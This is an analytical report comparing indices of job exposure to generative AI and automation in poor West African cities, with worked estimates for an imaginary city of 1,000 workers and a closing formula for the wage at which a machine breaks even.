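The scores below come from Singulariki's *The GenAI exposure gradient*, a web page that republishes the ILO's results for 427 occupations. The third column shows how much each score has changed since the ILO's first index in 2023.

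| Job | Score, 2025 | Change since 2023 | In an exposed gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk | 0.70 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Bank teller | 0.58 | −0.14 | Yes |
| Accountant | 0.51 | −0.01 | Yes |
| Shopkeeper | 0.43 | −0.18 | Yes |
| Stall or market seller | 0.35 | −0.04 | Yes |
| Secondary school teacher | 0.30 | −0.03 | No |
| Taxi, car or van driver | 0.28 | +0.04 | Yes |
| Primary school teacher | 0.26 | −0.06 | No |
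| Street food seller | 0.22 | +0.04 | No |
| Hairdresser | 0.17 | −0.05 | No |
| Tailor or dressmaker | 0.15 | +0.02 | No |
| Domestic cleaner | 0.14 | 0.00 | No |
| Bricklayer | 0.09 | −0.01 | No |

Data-entry clerks have the highest score on the list, and bricklayers have one of the lowest. Tailors, hairdressers and cleaners also score low. Generative AI on its own is a small threat to the manual workers in the manual-informal claim. Motorcycle drivers score 0.25 and freight handlers 0.14, and neither group is in an exposed gradient.

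In the middle of the ranking, taxi drivers count as exposed and secondary school teachers do not, although teachers have the higher average score. The classification also depends on how much scores vary across an occupation's tasks. A driver's scores must vary widely, since software can do a few of the tasks and others require physically driving, whereas a teacher's must be more even. Lawyers, at 0.36, also fall outside the exposed gradients. A headline share of "exposed jobs" therefore includes some drivers and leaves out lawyers, which most readers would not expect.

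Informal cognitive workers score as high as formal ones because the index does not distinguish between them. Typists, such as a man who runs a typing bureau outside a court in Lagos, have the second-highest score on the list at 0.65. Bookkeeping clerks score 0.64 and translators 0.59, and all three occupations score at least as high as bank tellers.

Traders are the hardest to place, as they were in the survey data, because whether the index counts them as exposed depends on which occupation code the interviewer chooses. Of the two women in the previous section who sell the same plastic bowls, the one with a stall scores 0.35 and counts as exposed. Her most exposed task is keeping accounts and stock records, according to Singulariki's *Stall and Market Salespersons*. The woman who sells on foot belongs to a separate occupation that scores 0.20, and Singulariki's *Street Vendors (excluding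 Food)* puts all five of its tasks in the "not exposed" band.

Whether traders work from a fixed place or on foot greatly changes the totals. The imaginary city of 1,000 workers had 300 traders and shop sellers, 269 of them informal. If all the informal ones work from stalls or shops, they count as exposed under the index. The city also has 116 formal cognitive workers, but 35 are teachers, who are not in an exposed gradient, so at most 81 formal office workers are exposed. Exposed informal traders would then outnumber them by more than three to one. If all the traders sell on foot, none of them count as exposed.

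Singulariki's *Shopkeepers* puts the typical shopkeeper's task in gradient 2, and market sellers have a lower average, so both lean towards augmentation rather than automation. Clerks are more exposed to automation, because generative AI could do most of their tasks. In proportion to Ghana's urban figures, about 31 of the 1,000 workers are clerks. On the earlier assumption that 37 per cent of cognitive workers are informal, 11 of these clerks are informal and 20 are formal. Even with a few accountants and finance workers added, probably well under a tenth of the workforce in such a city has a job that generative AI could largely do.

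### The World Bank's study of 25 countries

Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025), in *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, applied a different index to individual survey records for about 3 million workers, from countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion. The index, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, is based on the abilities a job requires rather than its tasks. It links applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, to human abilities, then adds up how much each US occupation relies on those abilities. Demombynes and colleagues converted the results to ISCO codes and rescaled them to run from 0 (dancers) to 100 (financial managers).

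The average worker's exposure score is 37 in low-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income countries, 49 in upper-middle-income countries and 62 in the United States. Only 12 per cent of workers in low-income countries and 15 per cent in lower-middle-income countries fall in the study's highest exposure band. Demombynes and colleagues conclude that fears of large disruption in many of these countries may be exaggerated, at least in the near term.

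The low-income average is a poor guide to West Africa, however. It covers four countries, weighted by population, so Ethiopia, with a score of 36, dominates it. The other three are Rwanda at 39, Sierra Leone at 51 and The Gambia at 53. Sierra Leone and The Gambia, the two West African countries, both score above the average for upper-middle-income countries, and The Gambia is level with Brazil. Urban workers in Sierra Leone score 68, five points above urban Americans.

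Freetown's higher exposure score probably doesn't mean that AI could do more of the work there than in Chicago. Schooling cannot explain the score, since Gambians with no education score 51 and Brazilians with none score 37. The reason is probably trade. When Demombynes and colleagues compared low-income workers in the same broad occupation group, those in commerce scored 17 points higher than those in farming, and the self-employed scored 7 points higher than paid employees. Felten and colleagues based the scores on the abilities that American jobs require, but running an American shop involves more records, orders and staff than a woman with a small shop in Freetown handles. Sierra Leone's survey also dates from 2014 and covers only 7,650 workers.

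Demombynes and colleagues acknowledge that an occupation in the United States is likely to involve more sophisticated tasks than the same occupation in a developing country, and they treat their scores for poorer countries as an upper bound. To reduce this bias, they used four-digit ISCO codes, which separate 572 occupations, instead of one-digit codes, which separate nine. The finer codes matter in farming, where nearly half of American workers in the data are production managers, while nearly half of those in low-income countries are subsistence farmers or crop labourers. The average scores are 41 and 27 respectively. But even the finer codes can't distinguish between two shopkeepers in the same category who do very different work.

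Demombynes and colleagues also estimated how many workers lack electricity at home. The share is about 41 per cent in low-income countries and 5 per cent in lower-middle-income countries. Within low-income countries, it is 51 per cent among rural workers and 9 per cent among urban ones. The researchers assumed that people have the same access at work as at home, and where a survey did not cover electricity, they estimated access from similar countries. They also counted a household with a connection as having power even if the supply often fails. On these figures, lack of a connection does little to protect clerks in West African cities from AI, though it may keep AI out of many villages for years.

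### Formal and informal workers in Latin America

The best evidence on how exposure differs between formal and informal jobs comes from Latin America, where household surveys record both occupation and informality in detail. Gmyrek and colleagues applied the ILO's 2023 exposure scores to surveys from 22 countries in the region and sorted the exposed jobs into three groups.

| Group | Share of all jobs (%) | Where it is most common |
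|---|---|---|
| Automation exposure | 2–5 | Finance, insurance and public administration |
| Augmentation | 8–12 | Education, health and personal services |
| "The big unknown" | 14–21 | Retail, hotels, restaurants and other customer service |

The third group, the largest of the three, contains jobs that could move towards either of the others as AI develops. Most of the commercial work that supports West African cities would belong to it.

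Formal, urban, educated and better-paid workers are more exposed than others. Women and young people are more exposed to automation. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026), a modelling paper that reviews the Latin American studies, describes the gap between formal and informal workers as wide for both automation and augmentation. These studies commonly use four indices.

The indices are based on occupation, not on whether a worker has a contract, so formal workers score higher than informal ones only because more of them are clerks, accountants and managers, and fewer are cleaners and builders.

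Whether the gap would be as wide in a West African city depends on how traders are scored. Suppose each row of the imaginary city's table gets the ILO–NASK score of a typical job: 0.45 for clerks and technicians together, 0.38 for nurses, accountants and other professionals, 0.36 for managers, 0.35 for traders, 0.28 for teachers, 0.25 for drivers, 0.18 for cooks and other service workers, 0.17 for makers and repairers, 0.14 for porters and cleaners, and 0.11 for building workers. Formal workers then average 0.31 and informal workers 0.25. If all traders instead get the street vendor's score of 0.20, the averages are 0.29 and 0.20. Formal workers are more exposed either way, but the difference is modest because a third of informal workers sell things and many formal workers are teachers.

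Scores like these also assume that every worker could use the technology. Gmyrek and colleagues found that nearly half of the Latin American jobs that AI could augment are held by people who do not use digital tools at work. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler have since adjusted the scores for internet access and differences in task content.

### Why the indices disagree

The indices disagree partly because they cover different kinds of AI. In the World Bank study, bus drivers score about 50 and weaving machine operators about 25. On the ILO–NASK index the two are almost equal, at 0.18 and 0.17, most likely because the ILO considered only generative AI, while Felten and colleagues included image recognition and other abilities that matter for driving. The ILO–NASK index is therefore more useful for judging whether chatbots threaten bus drivers, and the World Bank scores are more useful for judging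 the threat from self-driving buses.

The indices also use different scales. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, in which housekeeping cleaners get exactly 0 and mathematicians exactly 1. On the ILO–NASK index, cleaners in private homes get 0.14 and mathematicians 0.56, so the ranking is the same but the gap is smaller. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a model could halve the time a task takes, which pushes answers towards yes or no, whereas the ILO asked for a degree of exposure.

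A change in method can affect scores more than a change in technology. Between the ILO's 2023 and 2025 indices, bank tellers' score fell from about 0.72 to 0.58 and the average for clerks fell by 0.09, although chatbots did not get worse at clerical work. The ILO relied mainly on GPT-4 in 2023 and added the worker survey and the experts in 2025. The workers and experts probably saw obstacles that the model had missed. Software developers' score rose from 0.34 to 0.53 as models became better at writing code.

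These differences matter less for countries than for occupations. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) ranks countries by exposure using the ILO's scores and finds that the order hardly changes with other indices. The main disagreements concern a few occupations, such as computing professionals and assemblers. We can be fairly confident that workers in Niger are less exposed on average than workers in France, but much less certain whether a market seller in Niamey is exposed at all.

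### The critiques of 2026

*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, objects mainly to how others use the scores by Eloundou and colleagues. The scores describe what a model could do in early 2023 on individual tasks in American jobs. Policy studies still rely on them three years later, often without the warnings that Eloundou and colleagues attached, including that their exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated" if lists of tasks do not represent most work properly.

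The most damaging evidence in the paper is a replication by Yin and colleagues, who gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. Their ratings were similar for purely physical work and for purely linguistic work, but differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine thinking with physical effort.

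The scores for bricklayers and typists are probably reliable, and so is the conclusion that generative AI reaches typists first. Market trading is partly manual and partly cognitive, and the models diverge on occupations with that mixture. Its score may therefore be the least reliable, even though market trading matters most to the totals in a West African city.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, found a different weakness by building an index of their own and varying its design. Seven openly available models rated 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of job descriptions. Each task $i$ in occupation $k$ gets a value $\beta_{k,i}$. It is 1 if a general-purpose AI system could halve the time the task takes, 0 if no system could, and $\delta$ if the saving would need extra software, a link to the firm's own data or the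 ability to interpret images. The exposure of the occupation is the average of these values, weighted by the share of working time $\pi_{k,i}$ that each task takes up:

$$E_k = \sum_i \pi_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,i}$$

Eloundou and colleagues had set $\delta$ at one half. Suppose the clerk in Accra from the first section spends 40 per cent of her time typing forms, which a chatbot could speed up immediately. She spends another 30 per cent answering questions about balances, which a chatbot could do only with access to the bank's records, and the last 30 per cent counting cash and calming customers. Her exposure is $0.4 + 0.3\delta$, which is 0.40 if $\delta$ is 0, 0.55 if it is one half, and 0.70 if it is 1. If an index counts jobs scoring above 0.5 as exposed, her classification depends on how much credit the index gives to software her bank has not installed.

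Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right value of $\delta$, because it is a judgment about how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. With $\delta$ at one half, the version of their index adjusted to match actual use of Anthropic's Claude counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do, but with $\delta$ at zero it counts more. The adjustment also moves exposure towards better-paid jobs. Because it reflects the habits of one company's users, they published an unadjusted version too. Readers interested in poor cities have reason to prefer a low $\delta$, at least for small firms unlikely to pay for custom software.

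Lund and colleagues describe combining several indices to make the scores more dependable. They summarise work by Frank and colleagues, who found that individual indices correlate weakly with each other and that none predicts unemployment risk well alone. A weighted combination explained 29.8 per cent of the variation in that risk between US occupations. Another option is to replace opinions with test results. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), a European Commission working paper, links 352 AI benchmarks to the abilities that occupations require.

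### How the index makers respond

The ILO accepts most of the criticisms, and its 2026 brief lists several of them: workers misjudge what AI can do, out of fear or unfamiliarity; language models may overrate their own abilities; and lists of existing tasks miss changes in how work is organised. Typewriter mechanics, for example, lost their jobs because offices switched to computers, not because a machine could repair typewriters.

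Paweł Gmyrek, lead author of the ILO–NASK index, stresses that it combines workers' views, expert review and AI models, and that other countries can repeat the procedure. Combining sources guards against the errors of any one of them, provided that workers and models do not make the same mistakes. Using Polish tasks also avoids the bias towards American jobs, though a Polish shop may be hardly more like a stall in Kumasi than an American shop is. Hurulle and Ekanayake suggest that national statistical offices collect their own task data, starting with studies of a few industries or occupations.

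The ILO calls its exposure scores early warning indicators and says they should not serve as forecasts of job losses. The scores leave out costs, so workers who earn less than the software costs may keep tasks that AI could do. The ILO describes its estimates of the share of jobs exposed as the upper limit of what full adoption could affect.

This answers critics who say the index predicts mass unemployment, but it also limits what the index can contribute to the dispute between the two claims. The index can show that generative AI overlaps far more with a clerk's work than with a porter's, but not that clerks in Lagos will lose work before porters do, because that also depends on robots, prices and employers' decisions. The ILO advises reading the scores together with current surveys of employment, wages and job changes, but Nigeria's published surveys are too old for that.

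## Skills, connectivity and local conditions: how far the indices hold in poor cities

Exposure indices give each job title one score, so a bookkeeper in Warsaw who works in spreadsheets gets the same score as one in Kumasi who fills in a paper ledger, whether or not either has an internet connection. Three recent studies try to correct for this. One looks at who is online, another at what people do under the same job title, and the last at whether a technology could do a task under local conditions. The corrections lower estimated exposure in poor countries, though much less for clerks than for traders and drivers.

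### Which exposed workers are online

In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) matched the ILO–NASK index to employment data from 135 countries and then checked which exposed workers have internet access. The ILO produced the paper jointly with the World Bank and describes it as a background study for the *World Development Report 2026*. Forty-nine countries had surveys detailed enough for the internet analysis, including six in West Africa: Benin, Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Senegal and Togo. The West African surveys date from 2021 and record whether a household has internet, so a clerk who is online only at the office counts as offline.

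In Mali, 12 per cent of jobs are exposed to generative AI, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs are online. So 1.2 per cent of Malian workers have an exposed job and could use the technology themselves. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs and all of them are online.

Offline workers are most common in jobs that AI would assist. Shop sales assistants make up a similar share of employment in Poland and Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of those in Poland have internet access, compared with only 4.3 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. Among drivers of cars, taxis and vans in Guinea-Bissau, 7.8 per cent have access. Across all the countries with internet data, AI is more likely to assist than automate 441.8 million jobs, and 66.9 million of the people in them are offline. Gmyrek and colleagues think the true number is higher, because many low-income countries have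 no good data.

Even well-off Malians mostly lack internet access. In the richest fifth of Mali's households, AI could augment the jobs of 26 per cent of workers, but according to the paper "only 22 percent" have the necessary internet access. This probably means 22 per cent of the 26, or about 1.1 per cent of all Malian workers. If it meant 22 per cent of all workers in this fifth, they alone would make up 4.4 per cent of all Malian workers, far above the national figure of 1.2 per cent.

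Graduates are much better connected to the internet. In low-income countries, 32.5 per cent of graduates have exposed jobs, not far below the 37.7 per cent in high-income countries. In the low-income group, 13.2 per cent of graduates face automation exposure and 72 per cent of those have internet access at home, so roughly one graduate in ten has both a job that generative AI could largely do and a home connection.

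These figures are rougher than they look. "Graduates" includes people who began a degree but never finished it. The low-income group has only seven countries, and for three of them (Ethiopia, Rwanda and Zambia) Gmyrek and colleagues had to estimate internet access with a statistical model. The model correctly predicted access for 83 per cent of the people whose access they already knew.

### Exposed jobs in richer and poorer households

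Within each country, exposure rises steeply with household income. In Senegal, 30 per cent of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6 per cent in the poorest fifth. The West African surveys rank households by spending per person, which is easier to measure than income where few people have payslips.

Gmyrek and colleagues also compared the living standards of whole occupations with the national median in 16 countries, including the six in West Africa. Exposed occupations below the median were almost all in gradient 1: some elementary jobs, drivers, handicraft workers and sales workers. Occupations in gradients 3 and 4 were mostly near the median or above it. Generative AI cannot do most of the tasks in a gradient 1 job, so it is more likely to assist than to replace most of the few exposed workers in the poorer half of a West African country.

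This finding describes broad occupation groups, so it can hide poor people in highly exposed jobs. A man who types letters at a kiosk falls in the same group as a secretary in a ministry, and the group's average is a poor guide to his circumstances. A junior clerk who lives with wealthy parents also counts as well-off, whatever she earns. Gmyrek and colleagues note exceptions, such as legal, social and cultural workers, who fall below the median in some countries.

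Among people of similar age and schooling in the same industry, the odds of having a job with automation exposure rather than an unexposed one were about 2.4 times as high for women as for men, and about 1.3 times as high in towns as in the countryside. Living in a town made almost no difference to the odds of having a job that leans towards augmentation.

### Different work under the same job title

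Researchers use two surveys to find out what people do at work. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) covers mostly richer countries, and the World Bank's STEP survey covers urban areas in low- and middle-income countries. Both record, for example, how often people read at work, use a computer, or solve problems that take half an hour of thought.

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, used these answers to give each worker an exposure score. They started from the ability-based index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Using American data, they estimated how far each of 35 abilities goes with particular answers to 18 survey questions. They then applied those estimates to workers in other countries:

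$$AIE_i=\frac{1}{Y_o}\sum_{j=1}^{35}A_j\sum_n \hat\beta_{jn}\,Q_{in}$$

Here $Q_{in}$ is worker $i$'s answer to question $n$, $\hat\beta_{jn}$ is the estimated link between that answer and ability $j$, and $A_j$ is the ability's exposure to AI. Dividing by $Y_o$, the number of relevant abilities in the occupation, turns the sum into an average. The bookkeeper in Kumasi now scores lower than the one in Warsaw, because she never opens a spreadsheet or writes an email at work. Across occupations in the United States, where the index began, the new scores correlate at 0.91 with the original index, so the method changes little there.

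With the original index, average exposure in the least developed countries is about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average, entirely because people have different occupations. With the task-based scores, the gap is 0.8 standard deviations.

Lewandowski and colleagues split each country's gap with the United States into parts. In its standard form, the calculation is

$$\bar e_c-\bar e_{US}=\sum_o s_o^{US}(e_{oc}-e_o^{US})+\sum_o (s_{oc}-s_o^{US})\,e_o^{US}+\sum_o (s_{oc}-s_o^{US})(e_{oc}-e_o^{US})$$

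where $s$ is the share of workers in occupation $o$ and $e$ is the occupation's average exposure. The first sum keeps the American mix of jobs and changes only the tasks. The second keeps American tasks and changes only the mix of jobs. The third adjusts for both changing at once.

Suppose clerks are 20 per cent of American workers and score 1 on an index, and everyone else scores −0.25, so the average is 0. In an imaginary poor country, clerks are 5 per cent of workers and score 0.6, and everyone else scores −0.45, so the average is about −0.40. Differences in tasks within the same jobs account for −0.24 of the gap, and the different mix of jobs accounts for −0.19. The interaction between the two offsets 0.03.

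Differences in tasks explain 78 per cent of the variation in exposure across the real countries, and differences in the mix of occupations explain 31 per cent. These shares sum to more than 100 per cent because managers, professionals and technicians in poorer countries both have less exposed tasks and are fewer in number, so adding the two effects counts part of the gap twice. An adjustment of −9 per cent corrects for this.

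Computer use seems to be the main reason tasks differ between countries. In a separate analysis, the share of workers in an industry who use a computer accounted for between 24 and 45 per cent of the variation, depending on how the researchers measured development. The mix of occupations accounted for 19 per cent, and workers' education and skills for about 17 per cent.

Lewandowski and colleagues found that exposure differed most between rich and poor countries for managers, professionals and technicians. Clerks had the highest exposure in every income group. Service and sales workers, who include most market traders, had similar exposure across most levels of development. If West African cities follow this pattern, the index overstates a Lagos bank manager's exposure much more than her clerk's, and the cognitive-formal claim applies mainly to clerks.

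Gmyrek and colleagues combined the ILO–NASK index with skills surveys from 46 countries. They estimated which kinds of tasks are associated with high exposure, then recalculated each country's score from the tasks its workers reported. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose.

Gmyrek and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about Ghanaian work than it appears. In the countries covered by the World Bank's STEP surveys, which ran between 2012 and 2016, 38 per cent of people on average did not answer the questions about reading, so Gmyrek and colleagues used the answers about computers to predict all the other tasks. Ghana's lower score therefore reflects how little its workers used computers at the time. In the 13 rich countries that Lewandowski and colleagues could follow over time, exposure rose in all but Hungary between the early 2010s and the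 early 2020s, mainly because more people used computers at work. Exposure has probably also risen among clerks in West African cities since they were surveyed.

The task-based scores also leave out the poorest countries. Lewandowski and colleagues made no predictions for countries poorer than Kenya, the poorest in their surveys, so Niger has no score.

### The same task in 124 countries

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) scored tasks separately for each country. It used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge 18,797 work tasks from O\*NET under the typical conditions of each of 124 countries in 2026, which produced about 2.3 million judgements.

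The model rated each task from 0 to 3. A task counts as exposed if it scored 2 or 3, meaning that employers in that country could hand a substantial part of it to technology at an acceptable cost and quality. The model also classified the technology by type, by whether it would mainly replace or assist workers, and by whether AI was essential to it. This measure is broader than the ILO–NASK index because it covers any technology, from payroll software to packing machines.

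Whether a task is exposed can depend on local conditions. Software already handles much share trading in Australia, but according to the model's assessment, Burundi lacks the electronic markets this requires. By the same assessment, ordinary business software could calculate bills in both Saudi Arabia and Burundi. In low-income countries, 43.2 per cent of tasks counted as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7 per cent in high-income countries.

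The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. In sub-Saharan Africa, it averages 15 per cent in the 16 low-income countries and 27 per cent in the 13 lower-middle-income ones. The low-income average is the better guide for Bamako or Niamey, and the lower-middle-income average is the better guide for Accra, Lagos or Dakar. The table gives the share of tasks exposed in selected occupation groups, averaged over all countries at each income level.

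| Occupation group | Low-income (%) | Lower-middle-income (%) | High-income (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 56 | 78 | 92 |
| Customer service clerks | 37 | 61 | 81 |
| Business and administration professionals | 23 | 48 | 70 |
| Shop and other sales workers | 22 | 43 | 69 |
| Street sellers and street service workers | 16 | 33 | 57 |
| Teachers | 11 | 27 | 43 |
| Drivers and mobile machine operators | 11 | 25 | 54 |
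| Cleaners and helpers | 6 | 20 | 55 |
| Building workers | 4 | 13 | 35 |

Clerks have the highest scores at every income level, as in the task-based scores. The scores of cleaners and drivers fall much more than those of clerks between rich and poor countries, because machines that could clean or drive are rarely practical in poor countries.

Much of the exposure in poor countries has little to do with AI. AI is essential to only about 35 per cent of exposed tasks in low-income countries, against more than 70 per cent in high-income ones. Software that follows fixed rules, such as a payroll program, accounts for more than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. Robots and other physical machines account for roughly 5 per cent in low-income countries and 25 per cent in high-income ones.

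Bank tellers in low-income countries have 66 per cent of their tasks exposed, and in most of those tasks the technology would replace the worker. But AI is essential to only 9 per cent of the exposed tasks, compared with 24 per cent in lower-middle-income countries. If a bank in Bamako cuts its tellers, the cause may well be ordinary banking software, in which case the loss would not support the cognitive-formal claim about AI.

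### How well the Atlas scores match real technology use

A language model may have little information about offices in Ouagadougou, so it is important to check against data from real firms. Garg and colleagues used a World Bank survey of the technology that firms use for tasks such as accounting and sales in 12 countries, including Burkina Faso, Ghana and Senegal. They left out one country at a time and predicted its firms' technology from the others. Country-specific scores gave a smaller error than fixed scores in 11 of the 12 countries and reduced the overall error by 12.6 per cent.

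That improvement came almost entirely from telling countries apart. After Garg and colleagues removed the averages for each country, industry and business function, the scores explained almost none of the remaining differences. The scores can distinguish Ghana from South Korea but can't show whether one Ghanaian industry is unusually exposed for Ghana. For the illustrative city, the general level of exposure is therefore more trustworthy than any single row.

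The scores also match some data on AI use. After adjusting for income, internet use and region, countries with more exposed tasks devote a larger share of their ChatGPT and Claude use to work, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.47. They do not use the chatbots much more overall.

The judgements also depend on the model that makes them. When Garg and colleagues gave the tasks, without naming a country, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the two models agreed on whether a task was exposed in 75 per cent of cases and gave the same rating from 0 to 3 in 48 per cent.

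### Why the result for informality changes sign

Countries with more informal employment have fewer exposed tasks, but technology would replace the worker in a larger share of them. This pattern could come from income alone, rather than from informality making workers easier to replace. Poor countries have more informal employment and also rely more on rule-based software, which tends to replace people.

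Garg and colleagues compared 92 countries and found that, at the same income per person, more informal countries have a smaller share of exposed tasks in which technology would only replace workers. The relationship runs the other way when income is not held constant.

Four invented countries, two poor and two richer, show how both results can be true. In one poor country, 90 per cent of workers are informal and technology would replace workers in 46 per cent of exposed tasks. In the other, the figures are 80 and 48 per cent. In the richer countries, they are 50 and 36 per cent in one, and 40 and 38 per cent in the other. Across all four, replacement shares tend to be higher where more workers are informal, but within each pair the more informal country has the lower share.

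Garg and colleagues suggest two explanations. Formal employment makes workers more expensive, which gives firms a reason to replace them. Formal firms are also more likely to have the finance and written records that automation needs. Both explanations support the cognitive-formal claim more than the manual-informal one, but the evidence for them is thin. The comparison is between countries, and the Atlas does not score informal and formal workers separately within a country, so it cannot show that an undeclared clerk is safer than a declared one in the same office.

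### A corrected count for the city of 1,000 workers

To see how much these corrections matter in the illustrative city, we start with job titles alone. As before, we count all the cognitive workers except teachers as exposed, which gives a maximum of 81 formal and 48 informal workers.

The number of exposed traders depends on how many have a stall or shop. If all 300 do, 46 per cent of the city's workers are exposed, a higher share than in Switzerland. If half do, the share is 31 per cent, close to the 30 per cent that Gmyrek and colleagues found in the richest fifth of Senegalese households, many of which are probably in Dakar. The count of exposed workers therefore includes half the traders. It also includes half the people in the drivers' row, on the assumption that they drive cars, taxis or vans and that the rest ride motorcycles or operate machines and are not exposed.

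To estimate how many workers are online, the count applies the 72 per cent rate for automation-exposed graduates in low-income countries to all exposed cognitive workers. For traders and drivers it uses the rates from Guinea-Bissau, 4.3 and 7.8 per cent.

| Group | All workers | Exposed by job title | Exposed and online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal cognitive | 116 | 81 | 58 |
| Informal cognitive | 68 | 48 | 35 |
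| Formal manual | 84 | 18 | 1 |
| Informal manual | 732 | 167 | 8 |

Informal manual workers are the largest exposed group by job title, but very few of them appear in the last column, which counts people who could use an AI tool themselves and is therefore a guide to who could benefit. More than nine in ten people in that column do cognitive work.

The figures in the last column are too low for a coastal capital today because they rely on data from Guinea-Bissau, which is poorer than Ghana or Senegal. The data are also five years old and include rural areas. If more than about 35 per cent of the exposed informal manual workers were online, they would again outnumber the formal cognitive ones.

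The Atlas gives a different kind of correction because it counts tasks instead of workers. Four traders with a quarter of their tasks exposed count as one full job. The next table multiplies the number of the city's workers in each row by the share of tasks exposed in the closest occupation group. Where a row covers several groups, it uses a simple average, so traders get the average of the scores for shop workers and street sellers.

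| Group | High-income conditions | Lower-middle-income conditions | Low-income conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal cognitive | 68 | 45 | 22 |
| Informal cognitive | 40 | 26 | 13 |
| Formal manual | 48 | 25 | 11 |
| Informal manual | 417 | 216 | 93 |

The exposed work in the city is equivalent to about 570 jobs under high-income conditions, 310 under lower-middle-income conditions and 140 under low-income conditions. Even 310 is probably about a fifth too high for Accra or Lagos, because the average lower-middle-income country in sub-Saharan Africa has 27 per cent of tasks exposed, against about 33 per cent in all lower-middle-income countries.

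Under high-income conditions, formal cognitive workers and informal manual workers both have a little under 60 per cent of their tasks exposed, because the Atlas includes robots and other machines. Under low-income conditions, the shares are 19 and 13 per cent. A formal cognitive worker in a poor city is therefore about one and a half times as exposed as an informal manual worker, but informal manual workers still do most of the exposed work because there are so many of them.

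The figures for informal manual work are likely to be overestimates. Nearly half of the 216 comes from traders, whose scores are based on tasks taken from descriptions of American jobs, a weakness shared by the World Bank study's scores. Garg and colleagues also found that the model tended to rate tasks as harder to automate when they depend on trust and local knowledge, such as selling on credit to a neighbour.

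Very little of this work would go to AI in the poorest cities. If AI is essential to 35 per cent of the exposed tasks, it accounts for about 50 of the 140 jobs' worth of exposed work under low-income conditions. Physical machines would account for about 7, at the 5 per cent share that Garg and colleagues found. The claim about manual informal work would come true only if machines accounted for far more than that, though cheaper machines could change the figure.

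### Does a poor connection protect workers?

AI can affect the jobs of workers who are offline, because their employers or customers can adopt it.

Suppose a tenth of the workers in an exposed occupation are online, as are half of the people who pay for their work. Then at most a tenth of the workers can use AI to do better work, but up to half can lose work to it. If workers' access is unrelated to that of their employers or customers, 45 per cent of the workers are offline but have employers or customers who are online, so they can lose from AI but not gain from it.

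For office employees, exposure depends on the employer's internet connection rather than their own. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that the digital divide does not protect the few jobs exposed to automation in low-income countries, because most people in those jobs are already connected. Their evidence is indirect because it covers internet access at home, which shows little about whether an office keeps its records on a computer. But an office whose staff have internet at home probably has it too, and few urban workers lack electricity.

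The Atlas suggests that poor infrastructure still gives clerks some protection. General office clerks have 56 per cent of their tasks exposed in low-income countries and 92 per cent in high-income ones. Paper files and unconnected systems probably explain much of the difference. Employers can remove this protection by digitising the files, and clerks have no say in that. The protection is also fairly weak, since more than half of the tasks are exposed even in low-income countries.

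Informal cognitive workers who are offline can still lose work to AI if their customers are online. In the city, 13 of the 48 exposed informal cognitive workers are offline. One might be a typist who works for students outside a university. He loses trade once the students can dictate an application letter to a chatbot on their phones, even if he has never used one. A bookkeeper for market traders is safer, because most of her customers are offline too and could not easily replace her.

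Online freelancers have the least protection, because their customers are often in rich countries. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study by Betai and Chen (2025) of one of the largest online labour marketplaces, where most clients come from high-income countries and most freelancers from developing ones. After the launch of ChatGPT, the number of outsourced service positions fell by an average of 39 per cent and the total value of contracts by 48 per cent. The fall was sharpest for skills that AI could more easily automate, so AI is a likely cause, although demand could also have fallen for other reasons. A fairly small group of freelancers moved to more complex and better-paid work.

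For most traders and drivers, being offline mainly means missing out on AI's help. A market seller without a connection can't use it to manage stock, prices and records. She has little to lose from other people's use of generative AI, since a chatbot that can do arithmetic doesn't replace her, unless a connected rival takes her customers by answering orders faster. In the poorest cities, poor connectivity therefore does little to protect the workers AI could replace, and it cuts off many of those AI could help.

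## Cost studies: when a robot becomes cheaper than a manual worker

In the Atlas, physical machines account for only about 5 per cent of the exposed tasks in low-income countries. That share reflects what machines cost and could do in 2026. The manual-informal claim holds only if that share grows quickly, which depends on how soon a machine can do a porter's or a mason's work for less than the worker earns.

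### The break-even wage

The break-even wage is the hourly wage above which a machine is cheaper than a worker for the same output:

$$w^*=\frac{P\,\dfrac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}+M+E+S}{H\,q}$$

The numerator is the machine's yearly cost. $P$ is its price, and the fraction beside it converts the price into equal yearly payments that repay a loan at interest rate $r$ over the machine's $n$-year life. $M$ is maintenance, $E$ is power and $S$ is the pay of whoever supervises the machine. The denominator is the number of hours of human work the machine replaces each year. $H$ is the number of hours a year it does useful work, and $q$ is its speed relative to a person. A robot that works at half a person's speed needs two hours to replace one hour of labour.

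Whether a machine is cheaper also depends on the worker's pay. In The Gambia, informal workers earn on average roughly 40 US cents an hour and formal workers about a dollar. Masons in Accra or Lagos probably earn more than the average informal worker in The Gambia, so it is safer to compare each machine's cost with both figures.

### Three machines and a porter

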